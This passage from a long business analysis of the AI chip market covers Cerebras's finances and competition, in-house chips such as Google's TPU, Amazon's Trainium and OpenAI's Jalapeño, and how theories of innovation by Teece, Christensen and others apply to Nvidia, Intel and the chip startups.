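Third-quarter revenue was 55% higher than a year earlier. OpenAI accounted for 34% of it, and its share should grow as Cerebras delivers more capacity.

Cerebras prefers to emphasise "core" revenue, which was $230.9 million. It gets this figure by making two changes to reported revenue:

1. It adds back $36.4 million that accounting rules deduct for customers' warrants.
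2. It subtracts about $16 million that a customer paid to reimburse data-centre costs.

The second adjustment is reasonable, since Cerebras makes no real profit on those payments. The first is harder to accept, because the warrants are a real discount, even though Cerebras pays for it in shares.

第一财经's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026) reports a gross margin of only 20%, against the 35.7% analysts had expected. The same two adjustments would raise it to about 34%. Part of the remaining weakness may be temporary. According to Webull, Cerebras had been renting back some of its own systems from customers because it was short of cloud capacity, which lowered its second-quarter margin by about five percentage points. It expected the margin to improve in the fourth quarter, when its own data-centre capacity opened, and aims for more than 60% in the long run.

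Cerebras had operating expenses of $266.2 million in the quarter and lost about $224 million on its operations. Share-based staff pay totalled $155.1 million, which was unusually high because of the listing. 凤凰网's *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026) reports a "core" net profit of $29.8 million, which excludes such costs. Even with those costs excluded, the operations lost about $32 million. The difference between that loss and the net profit was probably interest on the money raised in the listing.

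### How long will the cash last?

Cerebras had $3.3 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of March. Its listing added about $5 billion after fees and taxes on staff shares. Sacra reports that the company expects to use up about $3 billion over 2026 and 2027, so it should still have several billion dollars at the start of 2028.

Cerebras's data-centre leases are a greater danger than its current losses. The company warns in its prospectus that the leases run for many years and are hard to cancel, while most cloud customers sign shorter contracts or pay only for what they use. If demand fell, Cerebras would still owe the rent. OpenAI's commitment covers much of this risk for now, if OpenAI can pay. OpenAI had annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as in September. At full capacity, the Cerebras contract would take 10% to 13% of that.

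A hostile takeover is unlikely. Shares issued before the listing carry 20 votes each, and directors, executives and the largest shareholders together held just over half of the votes when Cerebras listed. A buyer would need the support of at least some of them.

### The case that fast inference will last

Cerebras argues that people who have used fast AI will not go back to slow AI, just as they did not go back to slow internet connections. The best example is programming, where a developer waits while an agent reads code, changes it and tests it. OpenAI uses Cerebras for Codex-Spark, a fast version of its coding tool. Voice assistants also need quick replies. Cerebras says the security company CrowdStrike uses its technology to check network traffic with language models as it passes.

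Cerebras's cloud revenue rose 265% in the year to the third quarter. According to the prospectus, its ten largest customers of 2025 had increased their spending by about 80% within a year of their first purchase. The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because customers who tried the service and left would not be among the ten largest.

Larger companies' decisions are more convincing evidence that demand for speed will last. Nvidia paid $17 billion for Groq's technology, and AMD, Amazon and Nvidia have all agreed to combine their own chips with Cerebras's systems. Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told analysts that long waits for GPUs gave the company an opportunity to sell hardware.

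### The case that Nvidia and OpenAI will take the market

Even if fast inference becomes a large market, Cerebras may not keep much of it. Nvidia's LPX racks do the same job as Cerebras's systems, and Nvidia can sell them to customers who already use its GPUs and software. The partnership announced in December doesn't remove this threat. Prior suggests that Nvidia would rather supply the hardware for at least half of the work than lose all of it to a rival. If LPX improves, Nvidia could offer to supply the hardware for the other half too.

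OpenAI is developing its own inference chip with Broadcom and has agreed to buy four times as much inference capacity from Nvidia as from Cerebras. The chip cannot easily replace the 750 megawatts OpenAI has already committed to buy from Cerebras, but it could make the option on another 1.25 gigawatts unnecessary. OpenAI could also let each stage of the contract expire after three or four years. Amazon, another Cerebras customer, announced a competing chip on the same day as the Nvidia partnership.

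Cerebras is also poorly placed to compete for supply. TSMC is its only wafer supplier and, according to its prospectus, Cerebras buys order by order, without guaranteed capacity. If fast chips became common, Cerebras might have to cut its prices while its larger rivals got priority at the factories.

The OpenAI contract protects Cerebras from much of this competition until about 2028. After that, Cerebras looks less likely to stay independent, because its largest customers will have had several years to develop or buy alternatives.

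### Which figures to watch

In 2027, new orders and profit margins will be better evidence than revenue of whether Cerebras can last as an independent company. Cerebras expects revenue to triple that year to about $2.9 billion, but much of that would come from contracts it has already signed. OpenAI would have to pay for the capacity in its contract even if it had since found a better chip.

| Figure | If Cerebras keeps a lasting market | If Nvidia and OpenAI take it |
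|---|---|---|
| Contracted work from customers other than OpenAI, now at most about $6 billion | Grows by billions of dollars a year | Stays flat or shrinks |
| Core gross margin, now roughly 34% | Rises towards 60% | Stays low as Cerebras cuts prices |
| OpenAI's option on 1.25 gigawatts | OpenAI orders at least part of it | OpenAI uses its own or Nvidia's chips |
| Large customers' orders for LPX | Grow alongside orders for Cerebras | Grow while orders for Cerebras fall |

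Results for the fourth quarter of 2026, due early in 2027, will give the first indication. Cerebras has forecast core revenue of $310 million to $330 million, but the margin matters more. If it doesn't improve once the new data-centre capacity is running, the temporary shortage was not the main problem. Revenue from Microsoft should begin in the first quarter of 2027, and its size will better indicate how much a large cloud company is willing to spend on Cerebras.

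## Do the cloud companies' own chips show that specialisation pays?

OpenAI and Amazon, two of Cerebras's most important customers, also design their own AI chips. Google has done so since 2013. These companies can use their chips themselves and don't have to persuade anybody to buy them. Their results therefore help to show whether startups struggle because specialised chips save too little money, or because the chips save plenty but a small independent company is badly placed to benefit.

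The evidence mostly favours the second explanation, since Google and Amazon now run specialised chips in very large numbers. But part of their saving comes from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin, and they could also avoid that margin by designing a general-purpose chip.

### Google's first TPU

Google had discussed specialised chips since 2006 but saw little need for them, because its data centres had spare capacity that cost almost nothing to use. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that this changed in 2013, when Google projected that its data centres would have to double in size if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Google set out to build an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of a GPU, and was using it in its data centres 15 months later. It bought ordinary GPUs for training.

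The first TPU is built around a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers. The chip loads a block of weights into the grid and then sends the input numbers across it. Each multiplier passes its result to a neighbour, so the chip rarely has to write a partial sum to memory and read it back. The grid can do 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, while control circuits take up only 2% of the chip. Jonathan Ross worked on this TPU before founding Groq, whose chips have similarly predictable timing.

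Google tested the TPU on six neural networks that represented 95% of its inference work. One of them had to answer within about 7 milliseconds:

| | Intel CPU | Nvidia K80 (one of its two GPUs) | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per second within the limit | 5,482 | 13,461 | 225,000 |
| Share of the chip's top rate | 42% | 37% | 80% |

The CPU and GPU needed large batches to reach their top rates, but large batches kept users waiting too long. On average, weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 15 times as fast as the GPU and 29 times as fast as the CPU. Google would not publish prices, so Jouppi and colleagues used performance per watt as a substitute for cost. The TPU did 29 times as much work per watt as the GPU and 83 times as much as the CPU, excluding the host computer's power.

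The K80 was easy to beat because it had no fast 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's P40, released in 2016, peaked at 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second and drew 250 watts, compared with the TPU's 92 trillion and 75 watts. The TPU's peak speed per watt was therefore between six and seven times the P40's.

### Four TPU systems in one year

Google's second TPU could both train and run models, and for several years Google mostly used the same chips for both jobs. In April 2026 it announced two separate designs for the eighth generation. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* describes the TPU 8t, a training chip that can work in groups of 9,600, and the TPU 8i, an inference chip with a different network layout for quick answers. According to Google's figures, reported by NAND Research, the 8t delivers about 2.7 times as much training performance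 per dollar as the previous generation, and the 8i delivers 80% more inference performance per dollar.

Google has since added a version of the 8i for very long contexts and another system, the 8tx, for confidential data, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*. A company needs an enormous amount of AI work to keep four kinds of system busy.

Until this year, outside customers could only rent TPUs through Google's cloud. Google began delivering TPU systems to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026. Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that by the third quarter these sales were "a meaningful contributor" to the growth of Google's cloud business. Google says it has more than 100 significant TPU customers, and it has also agreed to supply TPUs through Oracle and a smaller company, Crux AI.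 Anthropic is one of the main buyers, according to 정 (2026) in *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다*.

Google does not publish its revenue from these sales. For 2027, Morgan Stanley forecasts $84 billion and Evercore ISI $75 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Evercore Sees Google TPU Sales Reaching $113 Billion in 2028* (2026). Either figure is less than Nvidia's data-centre business earned in its October quarter alone.

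Supply may limit these sales more than demand does. 台灣產經新聞網's *Google 開始銷售 TPU 晶片，正式跨足半導體供應商行列* (2026) reports that analysts cut their estimate of TPU output for 2026 from about 4 million chips to 3 million because TSMC could not provide enough advanced packaging. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said computing power goes first to the company's most advanced AI research, then to products such as Search and YouTube, and then to cloud customers. An AI laboratory that buys TPUs therefore depends on a competitor that puts its own research first. Nvidia and the chip startups have little or no such conflict.

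### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon got its chip designers by buying Annapurna Labs in 2015. The team first made networking chips and CPUs for Amazon's cloud, then an inference chip called Inferentia. Amazon announced Trainium in 2020. In October 2025 it said it had built a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, Trainium's best-known customer.

Amazon's custom chips bring in more than $25 billion a year at the current rate, and that rate is more than doubling annually (Chen, 2026, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*). That figure includes Amazon's CPUs and other chips, so Trainium brings in less. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, says its TPU business is more than twice the size of the next largest cloud company's chip business.

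Trainium took a long time to become competitive. In December 2026, Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) wrote in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Amazon had "finally proven itself", because Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell system, in SemiAnalysis's tests. That was six years after Amazon announced the first Trainium and eleven years after it bought Annapurna, longer than most venture capitalists would have waited.

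Anthropic's orders are good evidence that TPUs and Trainium can run leading models, but weaker evidence that these chips would win in an open market. Google and Amazon have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so they have helped finance their own customer. Anthropic also wants several suppliers, so its orders need not mean it prefers these designs.

Amazon plans to follow Google in offering its own chips, called Trainium, outside its cloud. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects to do so "late in 2027", according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans to Make Trainium Available Beyond AWS in Late 2027* (2026). Amazon has also announced Trainium3SR, an SRAM-based chip for fast decode. It will do the same job as Groq's and Cerebras's chips, and Amazon can offer it to its existing cloud customers.

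### Why is it easier to build a chip for yourself?

Google knew in 2013 that it would use the first TPU because it already had workloads to run on it. A startup has to design and pay for its chip before looking for customers, who may want something else by then.

Google also knew exactly what work its chip had to do. All nine papers on neural-network chips at the main computer architecture conference of 2016 concentrated on convolutional networks, the kind used to recognise images. Those networks made up only 5% of Google's inference work, so an outside company that followed the research would have designed its chip for the wrong workload.

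Software is also less of an obstacle. Google's developers wrote their networks in its own TensorFlow, and each network took only 100 to 1,500 lines of code, so Google could move them to the TPU without asking thousands of outside programmers to learn anything new. Google could also tolerate an unfinished product. The TPU wasted part of its on-chip memory for its first 18 months, until Google's engineers wrote a better program to manage that memory.

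The company also avoids Nvidia's margin. Suppose an Nvidia GPU costs $35,000, and a company can get a chip that does the same work for $20,000 after spending $500 million on the design. It saves $15,000 per chip, so it breaks even at

$500,000,000 ÷ $15,000 ≈ 33,000 chips.

These figures are illustrative. If Google makes 3 million TPUs this year, it makes 33,000 in about four days. A startup that sold 33,000 such chips at $35,000 each would take in almost $1.2 billion, more than twice Cerebras's revenue in 2025.

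The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Illustrative case | Saving per chip | Chips needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| The chip does the same work as the GPU | $15,000 | 33,000 |
| A startup makes the chip and gives half the saving to its customers | $7,500 | 67,000 |
| Nvidia cuts its price by $10,000 | $5,000 | 100,000 |
| The chip does only 70% of the GPU's work | $4,500 | 111,000 |

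If the chip did less than 57% of the GPU's work, the company would lose money on each chip. The company also has to pay for software engineers and for a new design every year or two. Only a few companies use enough chips to justify these costs.

An in-house chip might pay for itself even if the company hardly used it, because a buyer with a credible alternative is in a better position to ask Nvidia for a discount. A 3% discount on 500,000 GPUs at $35,000 each would save $525 million. But Nvidia says it charges all customers the same price, so this benefit may be small in practice.

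### What Broadcom earns

Google develops its TPUs with a design partner, as do most companies with their own chips. The company decides what the chip should do, and the partner turns that plan into a layout that a factory can manufacture. The partner also contributes hard-to-design circuits, such as fast links between chips, and arranges production at TSMC.

Broadcom is the largest of these partners. Its AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in the quarter ending 2 August 2026, up 221% from a year earlier (Xinhua, *Broadcom Q3 revenue jumps 86 pct on strong AI demand*, 2026). Custom accelerators made up 73% of that, or about $12.2 billion, and the rest came from networking chips (Millward, *Broadcom Q3 Results*, 2026). Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion for the following quarter (24/7 Wall St., *Broadcom Q3 2026*, 2026), about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in nearly the same period.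 Its chief executive, Hock Tan, expects to ship $350 billion of AI chips over two years.

A cloud company that develops a custom chip with Broadcom avoids Nvidia's margin but pays Broadcom a smaller one. Custom accelerators earn Broadcom a lower gross margin than its other products and have pulled its overall margin down. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, told analysts to "stop focusing on gross margin", because revenue was growing much faster than operating costs. Broadcom also takes less risk than a startup, since it has a customer for each chip before it starts work.

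Google is trying to reduce its dependence on Broadcom. It has brought in MediaTek as a second partner for the eighth-generation TPUs. NAND Research assigns the 8i to MediaTek, but Tan says Broadcom is already shipping it. In August 2026 Google also signed a deal with a third design company, Marvell. The deal included a warrant for up to 59 million shares at $206.58 each, or about $12.2 billion in total, according to *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon* (Hart, 2026). Hart says Google issued the warrant to Marvell, but Marvell probably issued it to Google, offering its own shares to win orders as AMD did with OpenAI.

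### OpenAI's first chip

In June 2026 OpenAI and Broadcom presented Jalapeño, an inference chip that OpenAI plans to install at gigawatt scale. OpenAI says the chip went from design to production in nine months, with help from its own AI models. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives a figure of about 16 months from the first hiring to the finished design, which is still very fast.

OpenAI invited them to its laboratory in August to test its Jalapeño chip. Jalapeño produced more than 700 tokens a second when running the DeepSeek R1 model for one user, without drafting tokens in advance or using separate chips for prefill. It did more work per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips in almost every test. OpenAI's own figures show up to 1.9 times as much work per watt and 3.6 times less delay, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Made A Chip And It Is Fast'* (2026).

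OpenAI supplied all the numbers, although Shan and colleagues watched some of the runs. The tests also used short, single questions, which are easier than an AI agent's long sessions. More importantly, Jalapeño's real competitor is Rubin, which uses the same generation of memory and was already reaching customers. Shan and colleagues put the Vera Rubin rack at 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of an early Blackwell rack, so a lead over Blackwell may not be a lead over Rubin. Tan, whose company sells Jalapeño, claims only that it is "comparable" to Rubin on OpenAI's work, though he also says it can run leading models at half the cost of a GPU.

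OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is less specialised than early press coverage suggested. It uses HBM, as GPUs do, and ran several other companies' models in the tests. Roach (2026) reports in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* that OpenAI intends to keep the chip for itself for now but has not ruled out a wider release.

### Is the saving due to specialisation?

Performance per watt is the best guide to whether specialisation pays, because Nvidia's prices do not affect it. The first TPU did 29 times as much work per watt as the GPU that Google was using in 2015. In 2026, Jalapeño's best result was about twice the work per watt of competing chips, and its advantage over Rubin may be close to zero. The gap has shrunk largely because Nvidia has specialised its own GPUs.

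Comparisons of performance per dollar, such as the one Trainium3 won, depend on a chip's price as well as the quality of its design. Suppose a GPU sells for $100 but costs Nvidia $25 to make. A chip that costs its owner $40 and does half as much work would still do 25% more work per dollar. Amazon would have good reason to use such a chip, even though it would be worse engineered than the GPU.

Specialisation pays for the cloud companies, but a large part of the benefit today probably comes from avoiding Nvidia's prices. If Nvidia's gross margin fell from 75% to 50%, many in-house chips would be much harder to justify.

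### Teece's explanation of who keeps the profit

The economist David Teece gave a general account of such cases in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986). One of his examples is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI developed and began selling in the United States in 1973. The machine was complicated, so hospitals needed training and servicing, which established medical suppliers such as General Electric were better at providing. EMI lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight.

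Teece argues that an inventor's share of the profit depends mainly on how easily others can copy the invention and who owns the "complementary assets" needed to make money from it, such as factories, a sales force or related products. Patents, secrecy and the difficulty of the work affect how easy the invention is to copy. An inventor can rent or buy generic assets from many suppliers. But when an invention is easy to copy and needs specialised assets, the owners of those assets usually take most of the profit.

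For an AI chip, the complementary assets include software, data centres with enough electricity, reserved production at TSMC and a steady supply of AI work. Google has all of these, though it too is short of packaging. A startup typically has little beyond a chip design. If OpenAI went from hiring its first chip engineers to a competitive design in 16 months, design is also becoming easier to copy.

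Teece's theory also explains SK hynix's very high margin, since HBM is a specialised asset with few suppliers. The theory allows an inventor to sell at a good price if the buyer cannot copy the design quickly. Nvidia could not have copied Groq's design quickly, so the outcome for Groq's shareholders is consistent with the theory. However, the theory is easier to apply after the event than before, because almost any successful company owns something that could be called a complementary asset.

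### Why do these companies still buy GPUs?

Nvidia's GPUs still run most AI work, as Wheatley (2026) notes in *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips*. The largest data-centre companies spent $60.1 billion with Nvidia in its October quarter, almost five times what Broadcom earned from custom accelerators in its August quarter.

Many cloud customers have software written for CUDA and want to rent Nvidia's chips, so Google and Amazon have to offer them. The two companies also can't make enough chips of their own to meet demand. Google was so short of computing power in the summer of 2026 that it planned to rent more from other companies. GPUs also protect the companies against changes in model design.

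In-house chips can also fail. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had abandoned an early inference chip after a disappointing small trial and in 2022 had ordered billions of dollars of Nvidia GPUs instead. Microsoft's second Maia chip arrived in January 2026, after a delay that The Information had estimated at six months or more. The carmaker Tesla disbanded the team behind its Dojo training computer in August 2025, though Elon Musk said a few months later that the project would restart.

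All three companies had plenty of AI work of their own and far more money than any startup, so guaranteed demand is not enough to make a chip succeed. But Meta and Microsoft could buy GPUs while they tried again, and both now have custom chips in use. When Graphcore's chip failed to sell, the company had no other business to pay for the next attempt.

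## Does the innovator's dilemma describe what happened?

Christensen's theory partly describes how Intel missed the AI market. It poorly describes the startups' challenge to Nvidia, because the startups with the fastest chips charged a premium for speed and sold to the kind of customer Nvidia most wants to keep, and Nvidia paid $17 billion so that it could sell such a chip too.

In Christensen's account, a disruptive product starts out worse by mainstream standards and sells first in a small or low-margin market. The incumbent's best customers give it no reason to enter that market. The product then improves until mainstream customers accept it.

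### The GPU against Intel's CPU

The GPU started much as the theory requires. It could not replace a CPU, and it sold first to gamers, then to scientists with little money. In an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026), Huang's biographer Stephen Witt explained that well-funded researchers could already get time on a supercomputer, so CUDA appealed mostly to those who could not. Nvidia spent a couple of million dollars on an early medical imaging system that had two customers. Neural networks were an even less promising market. Witt's 2011 copy of the standard AI textbook devotes about 16 of its 1,100 pages to them.

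Intel had no commercial reason to pursue such buyers. People at Intel told Witt that they saw the threat coming but that investors would not accept lower profit margins. Witt adds that they may have been protecting their own reputations, but Intel's refusal to make hardware for OpenAI at cost supports their account.

But Intel kept trying to enter the market, launching accelerators that few customers wanted, whereas Seagate had a working 3.5-inch drive and chose not to sell it. Christensen's theory can explain why a capable firm stays out of a market, but not why it enters repeatedly and fails.

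The outcome was different too. Small disk drives eventually replaced large ones in the same computers, whereas GPUs mostly took on work that had hardly existed before. Intel still cannot make enough server CPUs to meet demand. The CPU sales it lost in earlier years went mainly to AMD, which sold the same kind of product.

### The fast-decode chip against Nvidia's GPU

Chips that keep the model in SRAM resemble a disruptive product in that they are worse than GPUs on the measure that matters to most buyers, the cost of serving large numbers of tokens. But their advantage is speed for each user, which some of Nvidia's customers already wanted and would pay extra for. OpenAI, for example, is a large Nvidia customer and signed Cerebras's largest contract.

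Groq and Cerebras also sold tokens to small developers. Those developers could already buy tokens from services that ran on GPUs, so Nvidia was serving them indirectly rather than neglecting them. These developers also brought in little money compared with Cerebras's customers in Abu Dhabi.

Nvidia's best customers therefore led it towards fast decode, and it prioritised Groq's design over its own prefill chip. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), conducted just after he unveiled LPX, Huang disagreed that Nvidia's latest announcements were a change in approach. The closest parallel in Christensen's book is Prairietek's 2.5-inch drive, which Conner's existing customers wanted.

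SRAM chips have not improved their way into the mainstream either. Small disk drives outgrew their users' needs, whereas models have been outgrowing SRAM.

### Cheap inference chips and custom cloud chips

A slow, cheap chip would be a better candidate for disruption. Intel's D-series can decode for a single user at less than a fifth of a B200's top speed, and Tenstorrent takes orders too small to interest its larger rivals. Nvidia has high margins and a full order book, so it has good reason to leave such customers to others.

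Low-end disruption also needs customers who get more performance than they can use, which Christensen calls overshooting. Customers who are paying more than before to keep renting old GPUs show little sign of this. Huang chose 3D graphics as Nvidia's first market partly because overshooting was unlikely there. He told the podcast Acquired in 2023 that it offered a lasting opportunity because the technology is "never good enough". But a company that sorts documents with a small model may already have more GPU performance than it needs, so a cheap chip could find its first buyers among such companies.

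Custom cloud chips have moved up the market in the way Christensen describes. Google's TPU began as an inference chip for Google alone, but later versions could train models and were used by outside customers. However, Google was a large buyer that could save money by designing its own chip, not an unprofitable customer that Nvidia neglected. Teece's theory of complementary assets explains this better than Christensen's theory does.

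| Christensen's condition | GPU against Intel's CPU | Fast-decode chip against Nvidia | Cheap inference chip against Nvidia | Custom cloud chip against Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse at first on the mainstream measure | Yes | Yes, on cost per token | Yes, on speed | Yes, on flexibility |
| First buyers in a small or low-margin market | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Incumbent's best customers lead it away | Partly | No | Probably | No |
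| Improves until the mainstream accepts it | Partly | Not so far | Not so far | Partly |

The cheap inference chip fits best, but it has had the least effect so far.

Huawei also has a market in which to improve a weaker chip, because US export rules keep Nvidia's best products out of China. But Nvidia wants to sell there, whereas in the innovator's dilemma the incumbent neglects a market because its existing customers want something else.

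### When the links between components change

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark gave a different reason why incumbents fail in *Architectural Innovation* (1990). They argued that a company organises its teams around how its product's parts fit together. If the parts stay much the same but the links between them change, the company's experience misleads it, and it may not notice.

Henderson and Clark studied the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. In older machines the patterned mask touched the wafer, while newer ones held it a tiny distance away. The parts were nearly the same, but keeping the gap exact depended on how they worked together. Kasper Instruments, a leading manufacturer, treated the new machine as its old one with a gap added. When its engineers examined Canon's more successful version, they concluded that it was a copy of their own machine.

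Intel made a similar mistake with Larrabee. It knew how to build cores, vector units and caches, but it combined them as if a parallel processor were just a large group of CPUs. Henderson and Clark's theory explains Intel's early failures better than Christensen's does, because it allows for a company that tries hard and still fails. It works less well for Nervana and Habana, whose engineers came from outside Intel and did not start from a CPU. Intel was late again when customers began to want complete racks instead of separate chips.

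Nvidia faced a change of this kind when operators began running prefill and decode on separate chips. It released Dynamo to manage the split and later put LPUs beside its GPUs. On this theory, a system that hardly needs Nvidia's links and racks would be a greater danger to the company, and Cerebras's wafer comes close to that for some models.

### Does a monopolist gain more or less from a new product?

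Economists have long disagreed about whether a monopolist or a newcomer has more reason to develop a new product. Kenneth Arrow argued for the newcomer in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year from its chip, and a new chip would make that one obsolete and earn its owner 130 a year. A newcomer would gain 130, but the monopolist would gain only 30 because it would lose the 100 it already earns. If developing the chip cost the equivalent of 50 a year, only the newcomer would have a reason to do it.

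Arrow's argument assumes that the monopolist keeps its 100 if it does nothing. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery, in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), considered what happens if a rival will get the technology instead. Suppose the monopoly profit is 100, and competition would leave the incumbent with 60 and the entrant with 20. The entrant will pay up to 20 for the technology. The incumbent will pay up to

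100 − 60 = 40,

even if it never uses the technology. It can outbid the entrant whenever the monopoly profit is larger than the two competitors' profits combined. This is usually the case, because competition lowers prices.

The Groq deal fits this pattern, since Nvidia paid about two and a half times Groq's latest valuation. Keeping a rival out could have justified the price on its own. The price equalled seven weeks of Nvidia's profit, so the deal would pay for itself if it prevented a loss of just under 3% of annual profit for five years. But Nvidia could also earn more from the chip than Groq could, because it already had customers and GPUs to go with it. Nvidia put the chip into production quickly, so it clearly wanted to do more than keep the chip from others.

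Buying out rivals gets expensive when there are several of them. If any one of three startups could reduce the incumbent's profit from 100 to 60, the incumbent would have to buy all three. If each held out for 20, the incumbent would spend 60 to protect 40 in profit. Cerebras, SambaNova and d-Matrix were all still competing after the Groq deal, so the deal cannot have given Nvidia a monopoly in fast decode.

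Jennifer Reinganum replied to Gilbert and Newbery in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983). In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the incumbent knows that a rival will enter unless it acts. In real research, nobody knows when a project will succeed, and the incumbent keeps earning its old profit until one does.

A simplified example uses the chip that would earn 130. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a rival will succeed and leave the incumbent with nothing. An incumbent that does no research can then expect to earn 80. If extra research gives it a 10% chance of winning the 130, that research is worth

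10% × (130 − 80) = 5.

The same chance is worth 10% × 130 = 13 to a newcomer that earns nothing now. The newcomer should therefore spend more on research, and is more likely to win. Reinganum's result depends on the new product taking most of the old one's market. If the incumbent would keep much of its profit anyway, it can regain the advantage.

Together, the two models fit the order of events at Groq. Startups funded the research before anyone knew whether SRAM chips would be useful for language models. Nvidia paid for the technology once Groq had a working chip and customers wanted fast tokens.

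Arrow's argument explains less, because Intel had few CPU sales to lose in AI training and Nvidia's LPX mostly adds to the company's GPU sales. The argument applies best to Intel's inference chips, which could have replaced some of its CPUs.

### How reliable is Christensen's theory?

The historian Jill Lepore attacked Christensen's evidence in *The Disruption Machine* (2014), partly by examining what later happened to the companies he studied. Seagate, his best example of a firm held captive by its customers, was the largest company in its industry when his book appeared in 1997. Most of the newcomers he praised no longer existed by 2014, according to a passage quoted in Electronic Design's *Lepore challenges 'The Innovator's Dilemma,' Christensen responds*. She also called the theory circular, because its supporters can blame any failure on a company's refusal to disrupt itself and treat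 any success as a failure that has not happened yet.

Christensen answered some of these points. Lepore had noted that US Steel was still the country's largest steelmaker despite competition from small, low-cost mills. Christensen replied that it now made sheet steel for the top of the market, according to Business Insider's *Clayton Christensen*. His theory predicts that established companies will retreat to the top of the market in this way.

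Christensen was less convincing about the iPhone. In 2007 he expected it to fail because he thought it was a sustaining product competing with Nokia's phones. He later said that it had disrupted the laptop. If an analyst can decide afterwards which product was disrupted, almost any successful product can count as disruptive.

Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Critiquing Disruption Theory*, agrees that the theory has gaps but distinguishes new-market from low-end disruption. This is useful for AI chips because the GPU's rise resembles the new-market kind, while a cheap inference chip would be the low-end kind.

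Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory on Christensen's own examples in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They took 77 cases from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel and interviewed about 80 experts on the industries involved. They did not mention disruption until the end of each interview, to avoid influencing the answers.

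| What the experts found | Cases out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| Those improvements exceeded what customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents could have responded effectively but did not | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

In *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (Digitopoly, 2015), the economist Joshua Gans objected that a company can be disrupted without overshooting its customers' needs. He would also have left out the survey's 24 cases without steady improvement, because the theory concerns well-run firms. Baatartogtokh replied that Christensen himself treats overshooting as the opening for disruption, and that the sample favoured the theory because Christensen and his co-author had chosen the cases. In *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, Vázquez Sampere objected that the theory has more than four elements and that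 the survey used too few experts.

Roughly one expert judged each case, so any single verdict could be wrong, but a few errors would not turn 7 cases into a majority. Gans is probably right about overshooting. Researchers moved their neural networks to GPUs because CPUs ran them too slowly, so the GPU's rise did not depend on Intel giving customers more than they needed.

King and Baatartogtokh also describe a startup that planned to sell a very thin camera and hoped that large companies would ignore such a "disruptive" product. An established company noticed it, released a better one and drove the startup out of the market. AI chip startups face the same danger if their chips appeal to Nvidia's customers.

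In at least 30% of the cases, newcomers did well partly because there were so many of them. If each of the roughly 150 companies developing AI chips had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%.

One successful startup would therefore be weak evidence for Christensen's theory.

### What Huang learned from Christensen

Huang knew the theory well. When Acquired asked for his favourite business books, he named Christensen's and called them "the best". Witt says Huang used to assign *The Innovator's Dilemma* to his executives and hired Christensen as a consultant. Huang told Witt that Christensen was wrong in some ways but refused to say how.

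Huang's strategy was to enter what he called "zero-billion-dollar" markets, which have no customers yet and so attract few competitors. This is close to Christensen's idea of a new-market foothold. CUDA is a better example of the strategy than early 3D graphics, which Huang has described as such a market. By Witt's count, about 40 companies were competing in 3D graphics by the mid-1990s, and Witt warns that Huang tends to adjust the past to suit his current philosophy.

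Huang also argued that market leaders must make their own products obsolete before a competitor does. In a talk at Stanford, summarised in STVP's *Trump Yourself*, he said that a technology company that isn't reinventing itself is "just slowly dying". Nvidia's yearly GPU releases follow this advice, but they are an easy test of it, because Christensen's disk-drive makers were also good at replacing one profitable product with a better one.

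A harder test is whether a company will sell something that lowers its margins. CUDA lowered Nvidia's margins for years, and the company was at least willing to announce Rubin CPX, which would have competed with its more expensive GPUs.

Knowing the theory of disruption was not enough to protect Intel. Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples* notes that Intel's Andy Grove appeared with Christensen on the cover of *Forbes* in 1999. Intel's leaders therefore knew about the theory years before Nvidia released CUDA.

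### Did Nvidia need its founder?

Witt thinks CUDA depended on Huang's force of will. In Modern CTO's *How Jensen Huang Built the World's Most Valuable Company*, he says that investors were furious about the spending and that gamers resented paying for it. He puts the cost at $1 billion a year, which is too high for the early years, when Nvidia's whole research budget was smaller. But the opposition was real, and activist investors bought shares and demanded changes.

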